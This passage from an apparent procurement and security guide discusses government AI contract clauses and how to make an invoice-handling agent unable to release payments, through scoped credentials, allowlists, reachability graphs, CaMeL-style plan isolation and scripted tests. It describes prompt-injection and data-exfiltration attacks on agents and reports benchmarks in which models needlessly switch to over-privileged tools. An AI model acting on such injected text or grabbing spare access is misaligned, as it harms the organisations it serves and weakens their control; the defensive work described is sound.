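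GSA issued the final clause at the end of September, and it took effect on 19 October 2026. The clause is a class deviation, a departure from GSA's normal acquisition regulation that serves as policy until the agency withdraws it or completes formal rulemaking. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that officials may also add the clause to existing contracts. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, the clause covers products including agentic systems, chatbots and document tools if language-model functions are a material feature and the system handles government data. The clause overrides conflicting terms of service, including those a user accepts by clicking a button.

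The provisions that matter most to a buyer of an inability changed as follows.

| Subject | March draft | June revision | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of harmful changes | Within seven days of identifying a change that weakens guardrails or behavioural constraints, increases bias or reduces truthfulness | Within seven days of identification, or as soon as practicable for unplanned or emergency changes | Within seven days of identification; again covers guardrails and behavioural constraints |
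| Government tests | Automated, at any time, with undisclosed benchmarks | Same right, but the government must reveal its benchmarks if it acts against a supplier for bias | Automated assessments of bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors the government chooses |
| Suspension | Until the supplier fixes performance problems | Until the supplier fixes performance problems | At any time |
| Supplier's liability for decommissioning costs | Reasonable costs after termination for bias failures, with no cap | Capped at a percentage the contracting officer sets in advance | Capped at 25 per cent of the affected order after termination for cause |

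### What seven days' notice is worth

The notice duty is the part of the clause most directly about safeguards. As *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Law Zava, 2026) points out, it gives no advance warning, because the seven days run from the day the supplier identifies the change. Suppose a supplier updates its model on 1 March, and the update makes a filter easier to get past. If the supplier notices on 22 March and writes to the buyer on 29 March, it has met its deadline, but the buyer has had four weeks of weaker protection.

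The supplier must also decide that the change is material. This test suits a filter better than a permission. A developer may reasonably debate whether a filter has materially weakened if it now misses 3 per cent of bad requests instead of 2 per cent. But if the agent's account gains the power to release payments, the change is clearly material, and a week is far too long to wait. R1 avoids this problem because any change to the account's permissions voids the claim, whether or not anyone considers the change material.

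Still, the supplier must use the notice to describe the change, its purpose, how it evaluated the change and any negative effects it found. A buyer could use this information to decide which tests to repeat. The duty applies even if the model's name stays the same, when the buyer might otherwise have no reason to look for a change.

The buyer should get more time when the supplier replaces a model. Before withdrawing a model, the supplier must make reasonable efforts to offer it alongside its replacement for 30 days if the change is a major version and 15 days if it is minor. The council's R3 requires three weeks of unscripted attacks by two testers, who could finish within 30 days if they started promptly, but not within 15. A buyer with requirements like R3 therefore has to negotiate a longer overlap, shorten the test, or switch off the affected function until the testers finish.

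Many suppliers don't control the model they sell. When a third party withdraws a model, the final clause requires the supplier to tell the buyer within five business days and use its best efforts to provide access to a successor. In an example from Law Zava, Anthropic gave developers 61 days' notice on 30 September 2026 that it would retire a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI had scheduled its evaluation dashboard to close on the day of that retirement. A buyer relying on both would have had to rebuild its tests while using them to judge a new model.

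### Tests, suspension and money

The government's right to run automated assessments could be more useful for checking an inability claim than the notice duty. The March text applied this right to the AI system "as deployed and configured for government users", and Law Zava reports the same scope in the final clause. The government can therefore test the product with its real tools and settings, and a supplier cannot answer a failed test by citing a better result for the model alone.

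The clause gives an agency the right to test a system but sets no pass mark. If an agency tried 300 times to make an AI agent release a payment and succeeded twice, whether the supplier had breached the contract would depend on its other terms. An agency that wants a system to be unable to do something has to add that requirement, with a tolerated failure rate, to its own order.

Secret benchmarks make this harder to agree on, but a supplier that knows the questions can tune its system to pass them without fixing the underlying weakness. The solution is to publish the standard and keep the test cases private. The council can tell its supplier that no invoice may cause an unauthorised payment, and keep secret the invoices its tester will send.

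The final clause is weaker in how it defines the standard. In *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing for bias but objects to the phrase "unsolicited ideological content" because people could understand it very differently. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology calls the final text a significant improvement but notes that an official could still use it to pressure a supplier. A clause about a payment would leave much less room for such disputes.

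The power to suspend is the clause's most useful remedy. The government can stop using a model "at any time", so the system doesn't have to keep running while the government proves a breach. The council would want the same power over its agent's account, and a way for clerks to process invoices by hand, since an office that cannot work without the agent will hesitate to suspend it.

The cap on liability is narrower than a buyer may expect, because it applies only to the cost of decommissioning the system, or taking it out of service. If an agency terminates a $2 million order for cause, the supplier pays at most $500,000 of that cost. The cap does not apply to money an AI agent has paid to a fraudster. R1 covers that loss separately by making the supplier responsible for losses from any part it controls.

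The final clause also requires a supplier to report a material violation within 72 hours and to provide summaries of an agent's intermediate actions through a documented interface. The summaries cover only what the system records, so the buyer has to check what it records, as with R1's payment log.

### Anthropic's refusal of "all lawful purposes"

The words GSA dropped from its clause were central to a much larger dispute. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It later relaxed its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, head of the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense), told the Department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts.

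Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) describes what followed, based on the court's opinion. On 24 February, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept the term. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March, Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the Department's systems presented a significant supply chain risk. On 6 March, the Department ordered Claude's removal within 180 days.

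Anthropic's two prohibitions restricted how its model could be used, not what the model was able to do. If an officer had broken the terms, Anthropic could have complained of a breach of contract, but only if it found out. The dispute was about who may decide how the model is used, and testing the model cannot settle that.

The Pentagon had a serious case against supplier restrictions. Congress, the courts and the chain of command already limit what the armed forces may do, and they answer to the public in ways that a company does not. A supplier's rules may also be vague. If a unit relies on a model to sort incoming intelligence, and the supplier decides during an operation that this counts as autonomous warfare, the unit may lose a tool it had planned to use. Eastman (2026), in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a ‘Supply Chain Risk’*, describes the principle that the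 Department should not have to rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. A customer with that concern needs assurance that the supplier is unable to interrupt the service, which is an inability requirement for the supplier rather than the model.

Anthropic's position also has merit. What counts as lawful use changes, and a law written before these systems existed may permit something that their developer thinks they cannot yet do safely. A company can also decline to sell a product for a purpose it objects to, and the customer can buy elsewhere. This dispute was unusual because the government restricted both its own use of Claude and defence contractors' use of it on Pentagon work.

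The company challenged the restrictions in two courts because the Department had used two legal powers. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that a federal judge in San Francisco ruled in August that one designation was unlawful. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, made under a 2018 law on procurement security, by two votes to one, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. The majority found "ample support" for the Department's view that keeping Claude in its systems presented a risk covered by that law. Anthropic said that it disagreed and was considering further review.

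The ruling upheld a decision under one statute and did not find that suppliers must accept every lawful use. It may still make suppliers more cautious about writing limits into government contracts. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), criticises the ruling for widening what can count as a supply chain risk and leaving contractors less certain of their position.

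A civilian buyer can avoid a small version of this dispute by recording who sets each limit. The council wants the provider's cyber filter to stay on, but it would not want the provider to add a filter that rejects invoices from a lawful supplier the provider dislikes. Because both filters are imposed from outside the council, R3 should list the safeguards the council has accepted and require its agreement before the provider adds others that affect invoice work.

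### OpenAI's cloud-only argument

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Department of War at the end of February 2026 and amended it in early March. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) includes extracts that allow use for all lawful purposes, and describes limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI relied partly on contract terms, as Anthropic had, but it also claimed that its models would be unable to power fully autonomous weapons. The Department would reach the models only through the cloud, and OpenAI argued that such weapons would need models on "edge" devices, meaning computers in or near the weapon itself.

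The argument has two premises:

1. The Department can use OpenAI's models only through a cloud service that OpenAI runs.
2. A fully autonomous weapon needs a model running on the weapon or close to it.

If both premises are true, the models cannot power such a weapon, even if they have the skill and would not refuse. This is a claim about affordances, and it is much better than a promise that the model will refuse. Someone with access to the Department's systems could check the first premise by finding out where the weights are and which machines can run them.

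The second premise is the weak one. A weapon that has to work under radio jamming, or react within a fraction of a second, needs its own computer, but a drone that circles for hours with a working data link may not. It could send pictures to a data centre, receive an instruction to attack, and carry it out without any person approving the choice. The delay might make it a poor weapon for some purposes, but it would still be autonomous.

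An OpenAI model in the cloud could also choose the targets before take-off, while a small, unrelated program steers the drone to them. No OpenAI model would run on the weapon, yet one would have made the decision that worries people most. Whether it had "powered" the weapon would depend on what that word means. The council's engineer had a similar problem after proposing to remove the release-payment tool, and found that money could move without it.

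Besides relying on cloud deployment, OpenAI said that it would keep control of its own safety filters, that staff with security clearance would stay involved, and that it could end the contract if the Department broke the terms. These additional protections are sensible, and a filter or a member of staff may notice a prohibited use and stop it, but they do not make that use impossible.

The contract's weapons wording is also conditional, forbidding the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Department policy requires human control. The main policy, Directive 3000.09, requires that commanders be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but does not ban autonomous weapons outright. One objection is that the Department could loosen the contract by rewriting its policy. OpenAI replied that the agreement refers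 to the laws and policies as they stood when it was signed. This reply addresses later changes, but not the concern that the existing policy already leaves room for autonomous weapons.

The March amendment added that the Department would not intentionally use the system for domestic surveillance of US persons. This is a use restriction, and the word "intentionally" makes a breach harder to show. Cloud access does not rule out surveillance, because data centres are well suited to analysing records.

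A tighter weapons claim would name the effect, as R1 does, by stating that no output of the system leads to an attack on a target unless a named person has separately approved that target. OpenAI could then offer cloud-only access as part of its evidence. The Department would have to show how every connected weapon checks for the approval, because OpenAI could not establish that from its side of the network.

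### European and Australian model clauses, and NIST's overlays

The EU's model contractual clauses for public buyers of AI are voluntary. The March 2025 version has a full set for systems that the EU AI Act treats as high-risk and a lighter set for others. An agent that matches invoices would probably need only the lighter set. The clauses follow the Act's structure, with duties on risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.

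Most of these duties concern how the supplier builds and documents the system. The Act's rule on human oversight requires that people be able to override or stop a high-risk system. This is useful, but it does not require that the system be unable to act without them. A buyer using the clauses can put R1 or R2 in the annexes that describe the system and its intended purpose. Without such an addition, a supplier could document the risks carefully and still deliver an agent with permission to release payments.

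Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, which advises federal bodies on buying technology, publishes model clauses that separate a seller's use of AI in delivering a service from the purchase of an AI system. The clauses for the first case rely largely on disclosure and the buyer's consent. Under them, a council would learn if its bookkeeping contractor began using an AI agent and could object, but it would need its own requirement to keep the agent away from the bank account.

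NIST's control overlays could fill gaps in these contracts. An overlay selects controls from the catalogue described earlier and adjusts them for a particular kind of system. For agents, it could turn a general rule such as least privilege into settings an assessor can inspect. NIST lists agents among the proposed use cases for overlays, but an overlay would bind a supplier only if a contract or another rule required it.

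A buyer can already write the underlying controls into a contract by citing AC-6 beside R1 and AC-4 beside R2. The catalogue gives the supplier and the assessor a shared name for each control, and the council's own sentence defines what would count as a failure.

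## Limiting an agent's tools, credentials and network access

### The path of one tool call

A control such as least privilege can be applied at several places in a running agent. Suppose the invented council's agent has read an invoice for £1,240 and matched it to purchase order 4417. The model writes a tool call that names the operation `create_draft` and gives a supplier number, an amount and an order number, but nothing has happened outside the model yet.

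The harness reads the text and checks that `create_draft` is one of the agent's tools and that the details have the right form. A policy check then determines whether this agent, on this task, may perform this operation on this record. If so, the harness attaches a credential, a secret that identifies the calling account to the payment system. The request then passes through a network boundary that allows connections only to certain addresses. The payment system looks up the account's rights and creates the draft.

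A limit can be enforced at any of these stages after the model's output. Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, a design published by the network company Cloudflare, recommends enforcing limits in both the harness and the network, because they fail differently. A request that exploits a bug in the harness is still subject to the network's rules, and a mistake in the network settings doesn't give the agent a new tool. For R1, the ban on unapproved payments, the payment system's own check matters most, since it works even if everything the supplier built has failed.

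A limit written only in the prompt comes before all of these stages. The model receives "Never release a payment" as text, just as it receives the invoice. Developers train models to rank an operator's instructions above a stranger's, which makes the model more likely to follow the limit, but the harness will still release a payment if the model calls for it and nothing else stops it. Silverlock argues that a limit someone can talk their way past is not a boundary.

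### What models do with spare access

Asking models to stay within limits might be enough if they used only the access they needed. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) uses a benchmark called ToolPrivBench to test whether they do. Each of its 544 simulated scenarios gives a model a task and six tools, any of which can complete the task. Three are ordinary and three have more power than the task needs. For example, to change an employee's manager, the model can use the normal personnel form or write directly to the employee database. The ordinary tools at first return temporary errors unrelated to permissions. A model fails if, within five turns, it uses a more powerful tool before trying all three ordinary ones.

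Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30 per cent of scenarios. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had the highest rate at 64.9 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10 per cent. Errors made the behaviour more common. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in 5 scenarios, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. A buyer who watches a demonstration without errors may therefore learn little about what the agent will do during an outage.

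Training a model to refuse harmful requests did not reliably reduce unnecessary escalation. When Yang and colleagues applied one such method to Qwen2.5-7B, its score on a test of harmful behaviour fell from 41.9 to 6.7 per cent, but its rate of unnecessary escalation rose from 50.4 to 60.7 per cent.

In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) reran all the scenarios on eight models in October. They tried labelling each tool with its level of privilege, instructing the model to prefer the least powerful tool, and doing both. Doing both cut the failure rate of the large model Qwen3.5-397B from 38.4 to 2.9 per cent, but the model still used a powerful tool at some point in 39.3 per cent of scenarios. Models often tried each ordinary tool once and then switched to a powerful one, although retrying any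 of the ordinary ones would have worked. On Qwen3-8B, the instruction alone barely changed the share of scenarios in which the model used a powerful tool (71.7 per cent, against 70.4 without it).

The scenarios are artificial, and newer models have replaced most of those tested, so the percentages don't carry over to products on sale now. A person whose usual software keeps failing might also reasonably try another tool. Still, the variation between models is a good reason to withhold a powerful tool rather than rely on the agent not to use it.

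### Allowlists, arguments and the shell

A tool allowlist is the complete list of tools an agent may call, and calls to any other tool are refused. The council's allowlist might contain `read_invoice`, `find_order`, `create_draft` and `run_report`. Listing tools by name doesn't limit what the agent can pass to them, so a `create_draft` call could still carry another supplier's account number in the payment reference.

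The harness should therefore also limit the arguments the agent passes with each call. It can require that the supplier matches the purchase order, that the amount doesn't exceed the order's unpaid balance, and that the reference is the invoice number. The payment system should take the bank account from the supplier's record rather than from an argument, so that the agent cannot supply a false one.

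These checks work only if they cover the request that runs. Silverlock recommends that the harness finalize the complete request, including the recipient and any other detail that affects its scope, before checking it, and then execute that same request. The Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, does not define such checks for individual tools and arguments, so a supplier that mentions the protocol still has to explain where its argument checks are.

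A short allowlist can also permit a wide range of actions. If its only entry is `run_command`, the agent has a shell, a command line that can start almost any program. The agent can then do nearly everything that the account running the shell can do, which may include reading stored passwords, installing software and opening network connections. Code interpreters, web browsers and tools that accept any database query raise the same problem to varying degrees.

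Blocking particular commands is a poor way to limit an agent that has a shell, because the agent can get the same effect in other ways. If the harness blocks the command that deletes a file, the agent can write a short program that deletes it. The harness can check the instruction to start that program but may not detect what the program does next. The limits then have to come from the operating system and the network, which can also restrict the programs that the shell starts. An invoice agent doesn't need a shell, but a coding agent may, and a buyer should assume that an agent with a shell can do anything the operating system and network allow.

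### Credentials that are narrow and expire

Many organisations give software a service account with a long-lived key and broad rights. An agent might need that key for four minutes, but a thief who finds a copy in a log can use it for years.

Permission scoping limits a credential to particular actions, data and periods. Under the OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange standard, the harness asks an authorisation server for a token, a temporary credential that covers only a given service or set of actions. The council's token might let the harness create drafts for ten minutes. A second standard, DPoP, ties the token to a cryptographic key, and the harness keeps both hidden from the model. Every request must include a proof made with the key, so someone who steals only the token can't use it.

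Silverlock points out that the DPoP proof covers a request's address and type but not its contents, so it cannot show that the amount or supplier number is the one the policy check approved. The token's ten-minute lifetime also gives no protection if an invoice misleads the agent while the token is valid. For R1, the token's lack of any right to release payments matters much more than its short lifetime.

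### Sandboxes and outgoing connections

The operator of a sandbox decides which files the agent inside can open and which machines it can contact, but also has to check what is put in the sandbox. If an engineer copies in a settings folder that contains the payment system's password, the agent may be able to read that password.

Limits on outgoing connections should block every destination the operator has not listed. Read-only web access doesn't satisfy such a limit, since fetching a page can itself send data out. The Frontier Model Forum describes attacks that trick an agent into visiting a web address containing private data, which the site's owner can then read. Some developers respond by stopping agents from automatically opening addresses that are not already publicly indexed.

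An agent can leak data through permitted channels even if its list of allowed destinations is correct. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of an agent that is allowed to send email. An attacker's hidden instruction can make it put sensitive data into a plausible message. At the network level, that message looks like ordinary email, and encryption usually hides its contents. R2 limits the fields that each destination may receive, so the council has to enforce that limit in the harness or at a trusted relay that can read the traffic.

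Silverlock also proposes a "Trust Ratchet", which takes access away as a task proceeds. When the agent asks for protected data, the harness holds back the response until every enforcement point has applied the new restrictions. These restrictions stay in place for the rest of the task. The council's agent could look up an exchange rate on a public website before it opened an invoice, but not afterwards. This stops the agent from combining private data, untrusted content and external communication without permanently banning any of them. A coarse rule will also block harmless work, such as a second exchange-rate lookup for the same invoice.

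### Drawing the routes: a reachability example

The system as a whole can break R1 even if each of these limits is sound. The council can check for this by drawing the system's tools, accounts and effects as a graph, in which an arrow means that one thing gives access to the next. The invented system has the following arrows.

| From | To | Reason for the arrow |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | `create_draft` | The tool is on the allowlist |
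| `create_draft` | Account `invoice-agent` | The tool logs in with this account |
| `invoice-agent` | Draft payment | The account may create drafts |
| Draft payment | Clerk's approval | A clerk reviews each draft |
| Clerk's approval | Money leaves | The clerk can release payments |
| Agent | `run_report` | The tool is on the allowlist |
| `run_report` | Account `finance-shared` | The tool logs in with this account |
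| `finance-shared` | Money leaves | The overnight payment run uses the same account |
| `finance-shared` | Bank details change | The account may edit supplier records |

R1 allows money to leave only after a member of staff approves the payment. To test this, the council deletes the clerk's approval from the graph and follows every remaining arrow from the agent. If *G* is the graph, *H* the approval step and *F* the set of forbidden effects, R1 requires that

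Reach(*G* − *H*, agent) ∩ *F* = ∅,

which means that nothing the agent can still reach is forbidden.

The drafting route passes because it stops at the missing approval. The reporting route runs from the agent to `run_report`, then to `finance-shared`, and from there to both forbidden effects. `run_report` accepts any database query the model writes, so that clerks can ask for totals in any form. The database checks only what the account may do, so a query that changed a draft's status to "released" would succeed, even though no tool on the list has "release" in its name. Security engineers call this kind of tool a confused deputy, a program whose caller can get it to misuse authority that the caller lacks.

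Giving `run_report` a new account, `report-reader`, that can only read payment totals is a better repair than making the tool reject queries containing the word "update", which would leave the release right in place. The council also changes the password of `finance-shared`, in case the old one remains in the tool's settings. A new route that leads only from `run_report` to `report-reader` to payment totals replaces the arrow from `run_report` to `finance-shared`. The shared account keeps its rights because the overnight payment run needs them, but no arrow now leads from the agent to that account, so the agent cannot cause the forbidden effects.

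The graph also needs arrows for rights an account could acquire. For example, if `invoice-agent` can still edit user groups, it can join the group that releases payments. The agent must not be able to use a clerk's login either, or it could approve its own drafts.

Some arrows will prove harmless because the tool accepts only fixed commands. A missing arrow is worse because it makes an unsafe system look safe. The council should build the graph from the live system's settings, not the supplier's diagram, and give the routes to the tester as Annex B of R1.

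### Permissions for one task at a time

The repaired accounts still give the agent the same rights whether it is matching an invoice or producing a monthly total. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that works out which permissions a particular plan needs. It relies on OAuth, the protocol that lets an application use someone's account without learning the password. OAuth divides access into scopes, each covering a set of methods, such as reading or deleting an email.

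MiniScope first reconstructs a hierarchy of scopes from the services' public documentation. If every method in scope *A* is also in scope *B*, then *A* goes below *B*. A scope's name doesn't reliably show its place in the hierarchy. In Google Calendar, for example, `events.readonly` sounds broader than the scope for public events only, but covers fewer methods. Several scopes can also authorise the same method, as they do for 24 of Google Calendar's 37 methods.

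Choosing the smallest scope for each method separately can therefore give a poor answer. Suppose that a plan needs methods *a* and *b*. Scope *A* covers *a* and one other method, scope *B* covers *b* and one other, and scope *C* covers *a*, *b* and one other. Taking the smallest scope for each method means granting *A* and *B*, which together allow four methods, while *C* alone allows three. MiniScope treats the choice as an integer program. With *x<sub>v</sub>* equal to 1 if it grants scope *v* and 0 if it doesn't, it finds the values that

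minimise Σ cost(*v*) · *x<sub>v</sub>*, subject to Σ *x<sub>v</sub>* ≥ 1 over the scopes that cover each planned call.

The penalty for a scope is the number of methods it allows, though a developer can substitute another measure. The council would need a different measure because the number of methods doesn't reflect how dangerous they are. A scope with two methods, one of which releases payments, would get a smaller penalty than a scope with ten harmless ones.

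The agent submits its plan, the solver finds the extra permissions the plan needs, and MiniScope prompts the user to allow them once, for the session or always. The agent receives a session token. A checker inspects each call and attaches the user's real credentials only if the permissions cover that call.

Zhu and colleagues tested the system on invented requests for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom. The system added 1 to 6 per cent to the running time. When commercial language models chose the permissions instead, they found the smallest set 70 to 83 per cent of the time and added about $0.063 to the cost of each request in the most complex setting. The solver also found six connectors for ChatGPT and Claude that requested more access than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested access to 50 methods when 32 were enough, and it could modify and delete emails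 although its interface only offered a way to read them.

MiniScope doesn't control what happens inside a scope. If a user allows the agent to send Slack messages, an attacker may still get it to send one to the wrong person. A user can also approve a request that no user should be able to approve, so R1 needs a limit that a clerk can't raise.

*Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) describes an architecture that determines an agent's permissions from three sources. The agent's role limits which permissions it can ever hold. A classifier reads the task and selects the permissions the task needs from those the role allows. Rules taken from company policy then forbid dangerous combinations. A council's rules, for example, might let an agent read supplier bank details or send external email, but never both in one task.

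To support testing, Noyan built a set of 600 invented workplace tasks, each labelled with which of 15 permissions it needs. The tasks initially had 46 conflicts with the role ceilings, and revising the policy and the tasks together cut that to 3. Noyan notes that this doesn't show how well the architecture performs. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) later tested the complete system. A classifier with 355 million parameters, small enough for an organisation to run on its own machine, matched the quality of a leading model. Weighted by severity, the system removed 84.4 per cent of the exposure that fixed permissions create.

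That reduction is useful, but the remaining 15.6 per cent means it cannot support a claim of inability. The classifier can misread a task, whereas the ceiling and the forbidden combinations are fixed rules. If the right to release payments lies above the ceiling, the classifier cannot grant it, even by mistake.

### Separating commands from data

Narrow permissions limit which tools an attacker can misuse through hostile text, but the agent still reads that text before deciding what to do. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, makes that decision before the agent reads anything untrusted. It builds on an earlier design by the programmer Simon Willison, in which one model plans and has access to tools and a second model, without tools, reads untrusted text.

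*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains a flaw that the DeepMind team found in the original design. If a user asks the system to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in meeting notes, an attacker who can alter the notes can replace the address with their own. The document then goes to the attacker even though the system's plan hasn't changed.

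CaMeL therefore controls the data as well as the plan. For the council, a clerk might ask the agent to draft a payment for invoice 0457. The planning model sees only that request and the descriptions of the tools, and writes a program in a restricted form of Python:

```
invoice = read_invoice("0457")
details = extract(invoice, ["order_number", "amount"])
order = find_order(details.order_number)
create_draft(order.supplier, details.amount, order.number)
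```

A custom interpreter runs the program. At the second line, it gives the invoice to the quarantined model, which returns an order number and an amount. A sentence in the invoice such as "also change our bank details" can't add a fifth line, because the program already exists and its author never sees the invoice.

The invoice can still supply a false amount, so CaMeL attaches tags to every value. The tags record where the value came from and who may read it (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026, *CaMeLoT*). A new value inherits the tags of the values used to compute it. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short piece of code that allows or denies the call. The council's policy could require the supplier to come from the purchase order and could send any amount above the unpaid balance to a clerk.

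CaMeLoT adds a check before the program starts. It models every path the plan could take and tests those paths against rules such as "no change of bank details without an earlier approval". A plan that breaks a rule fails before it has used any tool, and the planner can try to repair it. The check handles loops conservatively, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

In two published tests, CaMeL completed fewer than half of its tasks, though it gave strong protection against attacks. *SecureClaw* (2026) tested an adapted version of CaMeL on AgentDojo, a standard benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks with planted attacks. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. The paper's own rival system, also called SecureClaw, completed 59, as did an older defence called Progent. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which also proposes a rival system, found that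 CaMeL completed 18 of 48 tasks with its data policies switched on.

CaMeL reduces task completion less for stronger models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested it without data policies, using five models on industrial tasks that several agents carried out together. The rate of completed tasks fell by 21.6 percentage points on average and by 13.4 for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. On a separate benchmark, CaMeL cut the average rate of successful attacks from 12.9 to 0.2 per cent. GPT-5.5 had resisted every attack in that benchmark without CaMeL, so any benefit for that model was too small to measure. An attacker who adapts to the model might succeed more often than a fixed set of attacks.

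Peters-Gill and colleagues show that the guarantee can fail when one protected agent passes untrusted material to another as an instruction. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted the design to agents that work by looking at a screen and clicking. The adapted agents kept up to 57 per cent of the performance of leading models. Hostile content could not add steps to the plan, but false information could still lead an agent to take an unsuitable branch already in the plan.

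The council may not need a planning model. Its agent does the same job for every invoice, so an engineer could write and test the four-line program once and use the model only for extraction. Much of the lost usefulness comes from tasks where the next step depends on what the agent reads, which is rare in routine invoice matching.

### The price of narrow permissions

For less predictable work, tight limits cause tasks to fail or require approval. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) report in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that fixed controls on data flow have lowered task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30 per cent. They argue that the usual comparison between protected and unprotected agents is unfair, because the protected agent gets no human help while the unprotected agent acts as if a person had approved everything. Many real products already ask for approval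 before consequential actions. Compared with that baseline, tracking where data came from reduced approvals by up to a factor of 1.5 without lowering task completion.

The agent Prudentia can also ask the user to approve a piece of data instead of each action based on it. If an email contains ten tasks, the user can approve the email once and let the agent do all ten. This saves nine interruptions, but if the user misses a malicious instruction in the email, the approval covers that too.

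Willison warns that frequent permission prompts make careless approval more likely. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, Zhu and colleagues found that MiniScope asked for confirmation on 18 to 60 per cent of requests, depending on how cautious the user was. A user who always chose "Always allow" soon saw no more prompts, because the agent already had every permission it asked for.

Logs can help an organisation adjust permissions without asking users each time. Silverlock suggests using them to propose removing rights that many successful runs never used, and to review refusals that coincide with failed work. A person should decide whether to make each change, because an unused right may be there for a rare emergency, and an attacker could repeat a forbidden action until it looked routine. Changes should apply only to later tasks.

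The council's clerks already review every draft payment. If the agent also asks them to approve each order lookup and monthly report, they will have less attention left for the drafts. The council should decide those smaller permissions in advance and reserve approval requests for releasing money and changing bank details.

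## Checking that access limits are in force

Once the council has set these permissions, it has to check whether the running system enforces them. A buyer can do this in four steps: list what the live system contains, attempt each forbidden effect with the agent's own credentials but without the model, run the whole agent, and then read the logs. The list comes first because testers can't try a route that nobody has written down.

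### Listing what is there

The council needs lists from the machines themselves, because a supplier's diagram shows only the system its engineers meant to build. The lists should cover the tools the harness has loaded, the account each tool logs in with, the rights of those accounts in the payment system, and the addresses the firewall lets the agent's server contact. A week of traffic records may also reveal connections that nobody mentioned. The council compares these records with the annexes to R1 and R2 and asks about anything that appears in only one place. In the invented example, the payment system's login records would show the agent's server using the account `finance-shared`, whatever the supplier's diagram showed for `run_report`.

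Asking the agent what tools it has is unreliable, because a model can leave something out and some products hide tools deliberately. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a gateway that checks agents' tool calls against access policies. According to AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, when an agent asks for its tools, the gateway leaves out any that the current policies would always deny. This is sensible, since a model is unlikely to call a tool it hasn't been shown. A release tool hidden this way will appear in an administrator's list, but a tester who asks with the agent's credentials won't learn that it exists or that one policy change could make it available.

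For data stored in Amazon's cloud, the IAM Access Analyzer tool lists every user and role in an organisation that can reach chosen data stores. According to AWS (2025), it repeats the check daily. It works out the combined effect of several layers of policy, which is hard for people to do by reading the policies one at a time. It covers only Amazon's own permission system, so the council would still need an export from its payment system.

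### Trying the forbidden effect without the model

The tester next writes an ordinary script that runs on the agent's server and uses the agent's credential. The script is run against a copy of the payment system, or against the live system with a one-penny payment to the council. For R1, the script tries to release a draft, change a supplier's bank details, create a rule that releases drafts automatically, add `invoice-agent` to the group that releases payments, and pass `run_report` a query that marks a draft as released. All five attempts should fail.

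This is strong evidence because an unauthorised payment can happen only if the model sends the request and the payment system accepts it. Tests of the model can only estimate how often it sends such a request, and the estimate may be wrong for a new hostile invoice or a new model. The script tests the case where the request is always sent. If the payment system's decision depends only on the account, the action and the target, one refusal shows that it would refuse the same request from any model, whatever the prompt.

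The script still tests only the requests it contains. If a rule includes a number, such as a limit on the amount, the tester should try values just below, at and just above that number.

Each batch of forbidden requests should also include one that ought to succeed. AWS's *Policy Integration Examples* demonstrates this with a refund tool that has a $500 limit. The test uses the same token to request a refund of $450, which should succeed, and one of $750, which should be refused. The printed example contains a mistake that shows why the first request is necessary. Its policy refers to the tool as `RefundTarget___process_refund`, but the code registers the tool's target as `RefundTool`, and the test calls `RefundTool__process_refund`. The gateway refuses anything that no policy permits, so both refunds would fail. A tester who tried only the $750 refund would record a pass, even though the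 limit did not cause the refusal.

Whatever reply the script gets, the tester should check the payment system to see what happened to the money. AWS's gateway has a trial setting that logs each decision without enforcing it. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* explains that when an administrator applies this setting to the whole policy engine, even policies marked as active can't block anything. The log could therefore show "deny" for a payment that went through.

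For R2, the script plants a made-up account number in the agent's files and tries to get it out. It requests a web address that contains the number, emails the number, looks up a domain name that includes it, and puts it in a payment reference. The tester runs the server at the other end and checks whether the number arrived, because an error message on the agent's side doesn't prove that the number didn't get out.

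### Running the whole agent and reading the logs

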